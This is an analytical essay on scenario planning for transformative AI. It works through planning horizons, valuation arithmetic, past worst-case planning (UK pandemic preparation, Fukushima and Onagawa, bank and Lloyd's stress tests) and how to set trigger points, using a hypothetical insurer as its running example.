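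AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the exercises have continued since. Around a dozen players act as the US president, the Chinese leadership, AI companies and AI systems, and spend about four hours deciding what each would do as AI improves. The exercises can reveal choices that a writer working alone would miss, such as an ally refusing to cooperate or a company hiding a safety problem. They aren't evidence that AI will improve as fast as the scenario describes, because the organisers set the pace of progress before anyone plays.

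The detail in *AI 2027* makes it easy to criticise and to check, and its authors have revised their dates as evidence came in. Scenarios that give only an arrow for "productivity", or describe AI only as "everywhere", are too vague to check or revise in this way.

### What organisations keep to themselves

Published scenario sets are weak evidence of how companies plan. Shell keeps its scenarios separate from its operating plan, so outsiders can't see how its managers use its Surge scenario or whether they have a more extreme, unpublished version. Unum's work on its 2040 scenarios became known because researchers wrote it up, which never happens for most companies.

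The bias could run in either direction. If the insurer's board discussed a future with 300 office staff instead of 4,000, it would have good reason to keep the paper confidential, because a leak would alarm employees and perhaps shareholders. A company might also publish a bold AI future to look modern and do nothing with it. Consultancies have a commercial motive as well. EY's page on its four futures, for example, promotes its AI advisory services.

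EY reported that half of the industry leaders it polled thought steady growth the most likely future, but the poll had asked which future they were preparing for. A manager can think steady growth most likely and still prepare for AGI, and the poll can't distinguish that manager from one who has never considered AGI.

Regulators hold better evidence. British insurers must send their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, their own assessments of risk and capital, including the scenarios they have tested. Those documents are confidential, but the authority could count how many contain an AI scenario, and record whether AI fails or succeeds in it and how many jobs, customers and premiums the insurer loses. It could publish the totals without naming any company.

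## Do fixed horizons leave out sudden change from AI?

Planners can leave sudden change from AI out of a plan in three ways. They may expect it only after the plan ends, they may forecast a few years in detail and assume that every later year will be steady, or they may consider it within the plan's period and reject it as implausible. A longer plan would catch an event expected soon after the end date, but it would make no difference if planners rejected the event whatever its date. So if the Prudential Regulation Authority found no AI scenarios in an insurer's assessment, the length of the plan would not necessarily be the reason.

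### An expected date beyond the plan

Say the insurer's analysts see an even chance that software will be able to do nearly all claims work within ten years. A manager who hears "about ten years" will probably leave this out of a five-year strategy. But ten years is the median, and much of the probability can fall well before it. The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance, *p*, in every year until it happens. An even chance of getting through ten years without it means that

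(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

so *p* is about 6.7 per cent. The chance that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 19 per cent for a three-year plan and 29 per cent for a five-year plan. On this assumption, the single most likely year for the event is the coming one, because it can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened already.

Published medians for AGI range from about a year away to more than twenty, depending on the forecaster and the definition. The same formula gives these chances:

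| Median | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 34% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 10 years away | 19% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 25 years away | 8% | 13% | 24% | 34% |

Successive short plans can hide how the risk adds up. Suppose the insurer's board plans only for events with at least a one in three chance of happening. Its current five-year strategy omits the software, which has a 29 per cent chance of arriving in that time. If the software has not arrived after five years, the next strategy omits it too, because the chance is again 29 per cent. Yet there is an even chance that the software arrives during one of those two strategies. The board's rule is at fault, because it is based only on how likely an event is and not on how much the event would cost.

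A constant yearly chance may overstate the near-term risk. Many forecasters think AI still has to clear several obstacles, so they would put a lower chance on next year than on a year in the 2030s. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same ten-year median, a three-year plan covers only 6 per cent of the probability and a five-year plan 16 per cent. Forecasters can't date the event to within a year or two. If they could, a short plan could safely ignore it. The wider the uncertainty around a given median, the more probability falls in the early years, so disagreement among forecasters is a reason to include the event in a short plan.

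Slow adoption, by contrast, makes the offices less likely to empty within a plan's horizon. If insurers needed three years to put the software to use, the insurer's offices would empty within five years only if the software appeared within two. With a ten-year median and a constant yearly chance, the probability of that is 13 per cent, still more than twice the 5 per cent at which the flexible lease would pay for itself. A three-year plan would include no empty offices, even though the software that would later empty them might well appear during those three years.

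### Steady years after a detailed forecast

A company's accountants and investors have to look beyond the end of its plan, because most of its value comes from later years. McKinsey (2005) estimated that up to 80 per cent of a company's market value depends on cash flows more than three years away. *Straight Talk for the Long Term*, from Focusing Capital on the Long Term, a business initiative against short-termism, put the share at 70 to 90 per cent. But hardly any analysts forecast company results more than three years ahead, according to Schroders' *Why it pays to be long-sighted when investing*. Schroders has an interest in this claim because it sells long-term investing. Beyond their detailed forecasts, analysts assume a constant rate of growth for ever.

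For *What Drives Very Long-Run Cash Flow Expectations?* (2024), Paul Décaire and Marius Guenzel collected more than 40,000 of these permanent growth rates from analysts' reports on about 8,000 companies in 49 countries. The average was 2.2 per cent a year, and half of the rates were between 1.5 and 3 per cent.

A worked example shows how much this assumption can hide. Suppose the insurer owns a subsidiary that should bring in £12 million next year. Its cash flows grow by 2 per cent a year, and the insurer discounts them at 8 per cent. The subsidiary is worth

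£12 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.02) = £200 million

The share of this that comes after year five is (1.02 ÷ 1.08)⁵, or 75 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance each year, starting with the first, that the cash flows end for good, perhaps because customers can get the same service from an AI system for almost nothing. If *C* is the first year's cash, *r* the discount rate, *g* the growth rate and *h* the yearly chance of ending, the expected value is

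C ÷ [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − h) − (1 + g)]

= £12 million ÷ [1.08 ÷ 0.95 − 1.02] = £103 million

| | Steady growth | With a 5% yearly chance of ending | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | £49.7 million | £43.0 million | 14% |
| Year 6 onwards | £150.3 million | £59.7 million | 60% |
| Total | £200.0 million | £102.7 million | 49% |

A director who examined only the five-year forecast would find a loss of less than £7 million, which looks like an ordinary downturn. The full loss is £97 million, 93 per cent of it after the forecast ends. To reach the lower value by changing only the growth rate, an analyst would have to assume that cash flows shrink by about 3 per cent a year forever, starting with the first year. Very few of the analysts in Décaire and Guenzel's data can have made an assumption like that.

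The 5 per cent is an illustration. Transformative AI could arrive and leave a particular company in business, and companies also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Décaire and Guenzel report that nearly one in four North American public companies eventually go bankrupt, excluding those that disappeared through mergers, and that analysts lower the permanent growth rates they assume when a company becomes more likely to default. But analysts also rely heavily on national economic growth when they choose these rates, which works while economies grow at familiar rates. Transformative AI would by definition change the growth of the whole economy, so the analysts' usual reference point would change along with the company they were valuing.

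AI could also raise cash flows. If the 5 per cent chance were of cash flows doubling instead of ending, the subsidiary's value would rise by the same £97 million, to £297 million. If doubling and ending were equally likely, the expected value would be £200 million, the same as with steady growth. An accountant who needs only the average could then leave AI out, but a director who has to declare that the company will survive would still need to consider the even chance that the business eventually disappears.

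The investment research firm Morningstar used to assume that some American software companies could hold off competitors for 20 years. In *What AI means for US software companies' moats*, it cut the period to 10 years because AI had made the future of software less clear. It also lowered its growth assumptions, and its estimates of what the companies' shares were worth fell as a result. Henriques (2026) takes the opposite view in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, arguing that investors panicked needlessly and that Salesforce, Booking and IBM are thriving with AI. Neither treats the later years as settled. Valuers can evidently change their assumptions about distant years once they notice a threat, though Morningstar did so only after AI had begun to unsettle the industry.

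### Rejection as implausible

When planners reject an outcome as implausible, they treat its probability as zero, however long the plan is. A board can therefore learn more about AI from a three-year plan that accounts for a 19 per cent chance of an event than from a fifteen-year plan that rules the event out.

Planners can rule out sudden change without discussing it, by choosing moderate extremes for a scenario axis or by assuming that two factors always move together. The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though the office acknowledges that adoption of very capable AI could stay low, for example because of laws or organisations' habits. An insurer would want to test that future, because low adoption could last for years and then end quickly when a regulator changed its position.

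Shell bases its exploratory scenarios on what its planners call "plausible assumptions based on the data". This is reasonable for oil demand, which has a long statistical record. But for an event without precedent, judging plausibility by past data will favour futures that resemble the past, even over a longer horizon.

### Whether length or rejection matters more

Two published scenario sets give some evidence that fixed horizons are not why scenario planning leaves out sudden change from AI. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* and the 2026 British set both stop at 2030, yet both include scenarios in which AI matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work.

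Shell's scenarios run to 2100 but treat AI mainly as a source of somewhat faster growth. In Surge, Shell attributes part of that growth to AI automating white-collar business processes, so its planners did consider the kind of change that would empty the insurer's offices. They also observe that information technology has spread about twice as fast as new energy technology. But they do not consider automation reaching the point where software does nearly all office work. In Horizon, growth is just below 2 per cent a year, which is the analysts' steady rate again, in a scenario that covers about 75 years.

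Part of this contrast comes from the subject, since Shell's planners were studying energy. A fairer comparison would keep the authors and subject the same and change only the length of the horizon. The two British sets come close, because they share an end date and most of their uncertainties. The horizon almost halved from the first to the second, yet runaway self-improvement went from a wildcard to a full scenario. Officials wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities had advanced dramatically since 2023, which may help explain the change.

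One pair of scenario sets is not much evidence, and organisations can most easily be bold in scenarios, which don't commit them to anything. The OECD paper carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. The British set opens with a statement that it is not government policy, and Shell tells investors that its scenarios are not its business plan. Documents that do commit an organisation, such as budgets, viability statements and asset valuations, cover only a short period in detail, and outsiders have little evidence that extreme AI appears in them at all.

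Fixed horizons are therefore mainly to blame in valuations and in long commitments that a board checks only against a short plan, such as the insurer's lease. Valuations assume steady growth after a few years of detailed forecasts. Scenario sets and five-year strategies leave out sudden change more because planners reject it than because of the horizon. Unless forecasters are confident that the change is decades away, a good part of the probability falls within five years, so a strategy that omits it reflects somebody's judgement that it was too unlikely or too strange to include. Even when planners include an extreme scenario, a short horizon limits what they learn from it. In the British set, AI surpasses experts in 2029 and the scenario ends in 2030, before most employers could have reorganised around it.

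### The case for short horizons

The clearest advantage of short plans is accountability. The people who approve a three-year plan will usually still be there when it ends, so they can take credit for the results or have to explain them. A chief executive who signs a fifteen-year plan will almost certainly have left before it ends.

Short plans also avoid the guesswork of detailed budgets for distant years, and boards may not have the attention for longer plans. In a McKinsey survey of more than 1,000 directors, over half said they had only a "limited" understanding of where their company's long-term objectives would leave it in five to ten years. Those directors would probably gain little from a plan three times as long.

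Defenders of short plans also argue that planners can revise them often. A company that rewrites its strategy every year doesn't need to predict AI in 2035, because it can react in 2034. This argument holds for decisions the company can reverse in time once it sees a change coming. The insurer can stop hiring claims staff in a month, so an annual review is enough for hiring, but it can't get out of a building lease by revising its strategy.

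Frequent revision helps only if planners can see the change coming. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they suggest monitoring AI more the way trading firms follow markets. They also describe a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research inside a laboratory before companies elsewhere make much use of it. An insurer that reviewed its plan every week could still miss this, because outsiders would have little to observe.

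### Extending a short plan

Organisations can keep the short plan and add to it, most easily with an outlook beyond its end date, like the ones to 2040 in the newer British scenarios. Officials warned that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. The outlook for Slow Burn allows for a late breakthrough, but also for AI's economic legacy to remain modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. But a busy official can skip an outlook as easily as a list of wildcards.

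Planners can also match the horizon to the life of what they are buying. FCLT (2015), from the same initiative as *Straight Talk for the Long Term*, puts the average time companies take to turn over their assets at about 10.6 years. A gas turbine takes five years to develop and then lasts about 25. If transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median arrival time of ten years, the chance that it arrives within the life of the average asset is about 52 per cent, and within the working life of the turbine about 82 per cent. AI might affect the turbine only by raising demand for electricity, but the buyer should at least consider what effect it could have.

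The insurer's planners could apply a fifteen-year horizon to only some decisions. Sarma and colleagues separate actions that are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives from actions that make sense only if it arrives early or late. Training staff to check software's work is in the first group because the insurer already uses software. Signing an inflexible lease makes sense only if transformative AI arrives late, so the planners should put the extra effort into that decision.

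Longer forecasts improve valuations less than one might expect. FCLT recommends strategies that cover at least five years, and suggests that companies work out how much of their value comes from activities five, seven or ten years away. For the insurer's subsidiary, 75 per cent of the value comes after year five, 67 per cent after year seven and 56 per cent after year ten. Doubling the forecast from five years to ten would still leave more than half of the value dependent on an assumption of steady growth, and the extra five years would mostly be guesswork.

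It would be better to keep the five-year forecast and test the assumption about the years after it. Suppose the subsidiary is valued at £200 million and is for sale at £150 million. Under the formula with *h*, that price is fair if the cash flows have a 1.8 per cent chance of ending each year, which means an even chance of ending within about 38 years. A director who expects software to replace the subsidiary's service sooner than that should offer less, unless there is also a good chance that AI will raise its profits.

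## How well did planning for worst cases work in other fields?

Governments, power companies, banks and insurers have written worst-case scenarios for decades, and several of the disasters they described, or something close to them, later happened. The planning worked much better in some cases than in others. In two of the worst failures, someone had already written down a roughly correct estimate.

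### Britain's pandemic plans

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that gave the chance of a pandemic as 3 per cent in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It also warned that a bad one could kill 750,000 people. That yearly chance comes to about 14 per cent over five years, the period the national assessment covered until 2019.

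The country was nevertheless ill prepared. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains why in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). Officials described each kind of emergency through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which had to be severe but plausible. For infectious disease they kept only two:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
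|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that reached many countries but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. Their scientific advisers had said that an outbreak of that size was likely, and that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. In effect, the officials treated the lack of an estimate as a reason not to plan for a larger outbreak. They had scenarios for a familiar disease on a huge scale and a new disease on a small scale, but a planner using a grid would have noticed that they had none for a new disease on a huge scale.

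The influenza scenario was severe enough. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst case for influenza, though lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down. But officials had planned for the consequences of influenza and hardly at all for stopping a disease from spreading. The scenario included no countermeasures, and planners came to treat the deaths as inevitable, so they had no system for mass testing or quarantine and no estimate of what a lockdown would cost. The economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020.

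The inquiry returned to the subject in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain developed a reliable test in January 2020 but had stopped widespread community testing by March because it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity.

Officials rehearsed some of this in February 2016 in Exercise Alice, an imaginary outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. The participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody finished the paper on South Korea.

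Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. It lasted three days, involved more than 950 people and simulated an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers met in February 2017 to discuss what to do, but did not mention that conclusion, and their committee never met again. A new board took over the work, then went a year without meeting, from November 2018 to November 2019.

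Some witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, argued more persuasively that no government can plan for everything and that her unit didn't have the staff for several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that influenza deserved its place at the top of the list, but not that a coronavirus pandemic was unforeseeable. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, had warned in 2003 that another SARS outbreak might not be controllable, and asked for laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds.

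Mark Sedwill, the former cabinet secretary, told the Covid inquiry that the government acted slowly in early 2020 because it concentrated too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Nobody could have estimated that likelihood well in the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease. Officials could instead have asked which measures would still be available in a month if they did nothing.

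### Countries that had met SARS or MERS

After the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea added spare isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Both found and isolated cases early in 2020, and Taiwan also restricted international travel. By the end of 2021, Britain had reported roughly 2,200 Covid-19 deaths per million people, South Korea about 110 and Taiwan fewer than 40.

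The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment first report UK Covid-19 Inquiry published* attributes the preparation to earlier experience with SARS and MERS, and adds that digital contact tracing allowed Taiwan and South Korea to use fewer blanket restrictions. But experience of an outbreak can't fully explain how countries fared. Japan had no confirmed SARS cases in 2003 and still had few Covid-19 deaths. Canada lost 44 people to SARS, but by the end of 2021 its Covid-19 death rate was about seven times South Korea's.

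It probably mattered more that South Korea and Taiwan spent money on measures that work against many diseases, such as laboratory networks, which are useful even if planners guess the wrong virus. Britain had also learned from Ebola and created specialist units for dangerous airborne infections, but they had only eight beds in total.

Britain has since widened its planning. Its 2022 risk assessment used more generic pandemic scenarios, and the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced an influenza strategy from 2011. Officials invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island for Pegasus, a national exercise in 2025, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Funding for the improvements is uncertain, since the strategy gives England until 2030 to make them.

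### Fukushima and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the emergency power needed to cool the reactors, and three of them melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), but the water reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres around the reactor buildings.

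TEPCO's staff calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO found wanting after knowing full well the tsunami danger* and *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* describe most of what followed, and documents from a later lawsuit describe a meeting in September 2008.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the government asks TEPCO what it could do to withstand one |
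| June 2008 | TEPCO's management sees the 15.7-metre estimate and takes no further action |
| September 2008 | A paper for an internal meeting calls stronger measures "indispensable" |
| September 2009 | TEPCO tells the regulator about a separate estimate of 8.7 to 9.2 metres and says the water would not move inland; the regulator does not require action |
| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO gives the regulator the results of its 2008 calculation in writing |
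| 11 March 2011 | The tsunami strikes |

TEPCO said nobody had shown the estimate to be realistic. Its engineers had assumed that the source of an 1896 tsunami farther north could also lie off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. In *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the calculation had assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the waves would start. *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* reports that TEPCO argued in court that experts had disagreed about how to estimate earthquakes.

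In 2002 a government earthquake panel estimated a 20 per cent chance, within 30 years, of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. Some seismologists doubted that the southern part of the trench could produce one, and TEPCO took the disagreement as a reason to wait for more study. Waiting is a natural response to deep uncertainty, but a bad one when the loss would be enormous and protection costs little by comparison.

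The figures show how cheap. The Asahi Shimbun found an internal estimate of 8 billion yen for a barrier against a 20-metre tsunami. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident at about 21.5 trillion yen. Dividing one by the other,

8 billion ÷ 21.5 trillion = 0.04 per cent

or about 1 in 2,700. The barrier was worth building if the chance that it would prevent such an accident was higher than that. Even if it had cost ten times as much, the break-even chance would have been about 1 in 270. The sceptical seismologists would have needed to be extraordinarily sure of themselves to justify doing nothing. TEPCO could not have paid the whole cost of an accident, however, so its managers had less reason than the public to make this calculation.

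A wall might not have been ready in time, because the tsunami came less than three years after the estimate. Waterproofing the emergency generator rooms or putting spare generators on higher ground would have been quicker. The Japanese parliament's commission on the accident, NAIIC, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen and prevented. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company some 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2025. The higher court asked whether the evidence had been strong enough to oblige the executives to act, which is a stricter test than whether acting would have been wise.

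The Onagawa plant stood closer to the epicentre than Fukushima and met a wave of about 13 metres. Its reactors shut down safely, and local people whose homes had been destroyed took shelter on the site. When Tohoku Electric planned the plant in the late 1960s, many of its advisers thought 12 metres above sea level would be high enough. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who knew the history of tsunamis on that coast, insisted on 14.8 metres. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to about 10 metres, partly to make it easier to pump seawater for cooling.

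Hirai won the argument before construction began, when a few extra metres cost relatively little. TEPCO's engineers had a much better estimate in 2008, but acting on it meant changing a plant that had been running for decades. Luck also mattered at Onagawa, because the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and left the site with less than a metre to spare.

### Bank stress tests before and after 2008

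Banks ran stress tests for years before the financial crisis, and the tests gave little warning of it. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, reported that even the scenarios banks called severe had usually produced loss estimates no larger than one quarter's earnings. Many banks lost several years' earnings in the crisis.

Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, described that year how the Bank had asked firms, some time before the crisis, why their stress tests were so mild. One person replied that staff had no incentive to show managers a severe test, because in a disaster of that size they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. The anecdote comes from a single meeting, but it fits what happened in the crisis.

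Government tests failed as well. The American supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, had to test whether they could survive ten years of stress. Its scenario drew on a regional housing slump of the 1980s, which was much milder than a national fall in house prices, and it had not updated its model of mortgage defaults as lending changed. In July 2008 it still described both companies as adequately capitalised, but the government took control of them that September.

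The 2009 American stress test was different because banks had to act on it. The Federal Reserve examined the 19 largest banks, found that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital, and required them to raise it. Investors could also see that the government was ready to supply the money, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the test.

Tests with consequences can still use the wrong scenario. The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 bank stress test had interest rates close to zero. Rates rose sharply instead, which reduced the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, and the bank failed in March 2023 after heavy losses on them. It was not yet subject to the test, but it would have learned little from a scenario in which its bonds gained value.

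### Reverse stress testing

In a *reverse stress test*, planners define the point at which the business would fail, search for events that could cause that failure, judge whether any of them are plausible, and decide what to change. Britain's financial regulator began requiring the tests from banks and insurers in December 2010. The method makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, because every scenario has to be severe enough to make the firm fail.

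The largest recent exercise is the European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB told 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that could lower their core capital ratio by three percentage points. The banks came up with wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks, a much wider range than a single scenario written by the ECB would have covered. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East.

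The exercise also exposed weak planning. Some banks assumed they could keep increasing their lending during a crisis. Several lost a great deal of capital in their scenarios but had almost no trouble finding cash, although the two problems usually occur together. In their rescue plans, 59 per cent of banks would suspend or cut dividends and 40 per cent would sell portfolios or other assets. These plans look sensible for one bank, but the ECB doubted they would work if many banks tried them at once. An insurer that expects to sublet its offices when software replaces its clerks has the same problem, because other companies would be emptying their offices in the same years.

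There is little evidence that reverse tests change what firms do. The ECB said that its exercise would not alter its guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, although poor planning could affect a bank's formal requirement. The exercise also started from a fairly mild loss for a reverse test, a fall of three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio. The ECB chose that figure because European banks had lost a median of about 2.25 to 2.5 points in past crisis years. An average bank, with a ratio near 16 per cent, would still have about 13. Supervisors learned a good deal about the quality of banks' planning, but banks did not have to work out what would destroy them or build protection against their own scenarios.

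### Insurance, where scenarios cost money

Lloyd's of London is a market in which dozens of groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large and unusual risks. It lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, much of it on asbestos claims under policies that syndicates had sold decades earlier. It now requires syndicates to estimate their losses under a set of prescribed catastrophes. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* describes this as a test of both the individual syndicates and the whole market. Most syndicates could expect losses in the compulsory scenarios, so Lloyd's can add up the estimates to see whether too many syndicates insure the same stretch of coastline.

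The results limit how much business a syndicate can do. Under rules that Lloyd's set out for 2026, losses in any one of these scenarios may not exceed 80 per cent of a syndicate's required capital plus expected profit before reinsurance, or 30 per cent after it. (*Reinsurance* is insurance that insurers buy for themselves.)

A syndicate with £200 million of capital and £20 million of expected profit would have loss limits of £176 million before reinsurance and £66 million after. In the Florida hurricane scenario it would owe £165 million, of which reinsurers would pay £77 million. The remaining £88 million is £22 million over the second limit. The syndicate could buy another £22 million of reinsurance, insure fewer houses in Florida, or hold about £73 million more capital. If investors want an 8 per cent return on that capital, the last option costs nearly £6 million a year. A manager who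 thinks the hurricane unlikely still has to pay to meet the limit, and so has a reason to find out whether the loss estimate is right.

The 1-in-200 capital requirement likewise makes insurers in Britain and the EU hold capital against unlikely disasters. Supervisors also test whether firms can find cash in time. Lloyd's' *Liquidity stress test market guidance* tells syndicates to imagine a 1-in-200-year American windstorm on 1 October 2026, with falling investments and slow payments from reinsurers at the same time. In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority spent three weeks sending insurers news of one fictional disaster after another, including a market crash and a cyberattack. The Lloyd's Market Association called the exercise a "fire drill" for people rather than a check on models.

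Planning for worst cases has mostly worked well in insurance. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several American insurers in 1992, when many in the industry still set prices based on recent losses. In 2017 three major hurricanes struck the United States and the Caribbean within a few weeks. Lloyd's lost £2 billion but kept paying claims. Better computer models of hurricanes helped, as did the extra capital that regulators and rating agencies had pushed insurers to hold.

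The incentive is weaker for unfamiliar risks. Each syndicate also reports two "alternative" scenarios of its choice, and Lloyd's wants a written description of both starting with the 2027 plans. A syndicate worried about AI would probably include it there, where it would get some attention without being subject to the 80 and 30 per cent limits.

### What the successes share

TEPCO and the British government both had written scenarios that were severe enough, TEPCO's in tsunami height and the government's in deaths. But South Korea's laboratories, Onagawa's high ground and the capital at Lloyd's were physically or financially in place before the disaster. Somebody had already used a scenario to decide what to buy, how high to build or how much business to accept, so nobody had to revisit that decision during the emergency.

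Most of these measures also worked without an accurate prediction. Capital absorbs a loss whatever the cause, and high ground protects a plant from any tsunami that doesn't reach that height. Britain's pandemic plan depended much more on the virus being influenza. This favours robust strategies over detailed plans for a single future, but spare laboratories and idle capital cost money and tend to look wasteful to finance ministers in years without a disaster.

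Authority also mattered. Hirai could get his way because he was a former vice-president, and Lloyd's can refuse a syndicate's business plan. The people who ran Exercise Alice could only make recommendations, and nobody took charge of carrying them out. A useful rule for the insurer would be to attach a named person, a sum of money and a date to every AI scenario that goes to the board.

Almost every success followed a recent painful experience, which is discouraging for anyone planning for something new. The cases are also a biased sample, because people study Onagawa for having survived, while few write about sea walls that no tsunami has tested or preparations that would have failed. These cases show how planning for extreme events went wrong when the event came, but they can't show that such planning is usually worth the cost.

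### Where AI is different

Each of these hazards had happened before. Insurers have records of Atlantic hurricanes since 1851, which their models can use to estimate a 1-in-200-year storm. British officials could count three influenza pandemics in a century. Japanese engineers could consult written accounts of tsunamis going back more than a thousand years. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases, and the industrial revolution is only one, slow example of a comparable change. A 1-in-200 figure for AI losses would therefore be based on opinion.

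The lack of data does not make AGI rare enough to ignore. If the median forecast is 25 years and the yearly chance is constant, AGI would have about a 2.7 per cent chance of arriving in any one year, more than five times the 0.5 per cent threshold in the insurers' standard. Losses would come after the technology arrived, perhaps over many years, so this figure doesn't translate directly into the capital an insurer needs. But an insurer can't justify leaving AI out of its model by saying that the standard covers only likelier events.

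Insurance also works by spreading losses. Japanese reinsurers can still pay after a hurricane in Florida, and a bank can sell assets if other banks are healthy. AI could reduce the value of office buildings and clerical businesses in many countries at once, which would make it more like a pandemic than a storm. Unlike either, it could also make some of the same companies much richer. Building a power station on high ground has almost no downside, but an insurer that prepares for AI by refusing to use it might lose to rivals that do.

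AI may be easier to plan for in only one respect, the warning it gives. Seismologists could not have told TEPCO in February 2011 that the earthquake was a month away, but anyone can follow the published test results and sales of AI systems.

A reverse stress test suits AI better than the other methods because it needs no loss data. Suppose an insurer collects £2 billion a year in premiums, makes a profit of £100 million and spends about £200 million on its 4,000 office staff. A rival of the same size with good enough software might manage with 800 people costing £40 million, and use the £160 million it saved to cut its prices by 8 per cent. If the insurer matched those prices without changing how it works, it would lose £60 million a year, and £180 million of spare capital would last three years.

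The break-even point is a saving of £100 million, or half the cost of the office staff, less the cost of the software. The rival would need only software that handles most claims, not AGI, so the insurer could be in trouble well before its own offices emptied. The rent, at £10 million a year, is a small part of the danger, and a flexible lease would not save a company that took four years to adopt software its competitors already used.

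## What makes a signpost or trigger point work?

Planners use signposts and trigger points to make organisations start in time. A company that takes four years to adopt new software, for example, has to start four years before it needs it. Officials have tried signposts and trigger points with tides, epidemics and interest rates, with mixed results.

### From an assumption to a deadline

Planners build a trigger in five steps:

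1. They list the assumptions a plan rests on and pick those whose failure would do the most damage. The insurer assumes that its rivals will go on needing about as many claims staff as it does.
2. They find something observable that would show the assumption failing, such as the share of claims that a rival settles without staff.
3. They choose a threshold for it.
4. They attach an action, a budget and a named person.
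5. They check that the threshold leaves enough time for the action to finish.

The last step comes down to one inequality:

warning time > detection time + decision time + action time

Warning time runs from the day the threshold is crossed to the day the losses begin. Detection time is how long the organisation takes to notice, decision time is how long it takes to choose a response, and action time is how long the response takes to work.

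The insurer's board resolved to reopen its lease decision when a competitor reported that software settled half its claims. That trigger comes far too late for the larger task of adopting the software. The insurer's profit disappears when a rival saves about half the cost of its office staff, which would happen at roughly the same point, so the board would have almost no warning. If rivals publish figures twice a year, detection takes up to 6 months. The board then needs 3 months to approve a plan, and buying software, testing it and retraining staff takes another 24, for a total of up to 33 months. At the worst rate of loss, £60 million a year, the insurer would lose £165 million of its £180 million of spare capital before its own software worked.

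The right threshold is the rival's share 33 months before it reaches half, so it depends on how fast that share grows. The last column shows what changes if the insurer cuts a year from the action time by running a pilot now.

| Growth in the rival's share | Threshold if the insurer needs 33 months | Threshold if it needs 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a month | 17% | 29% |
| Doubles every year | 7% | 15% |
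| 2 percentage points a month | None is early enough | 8% |

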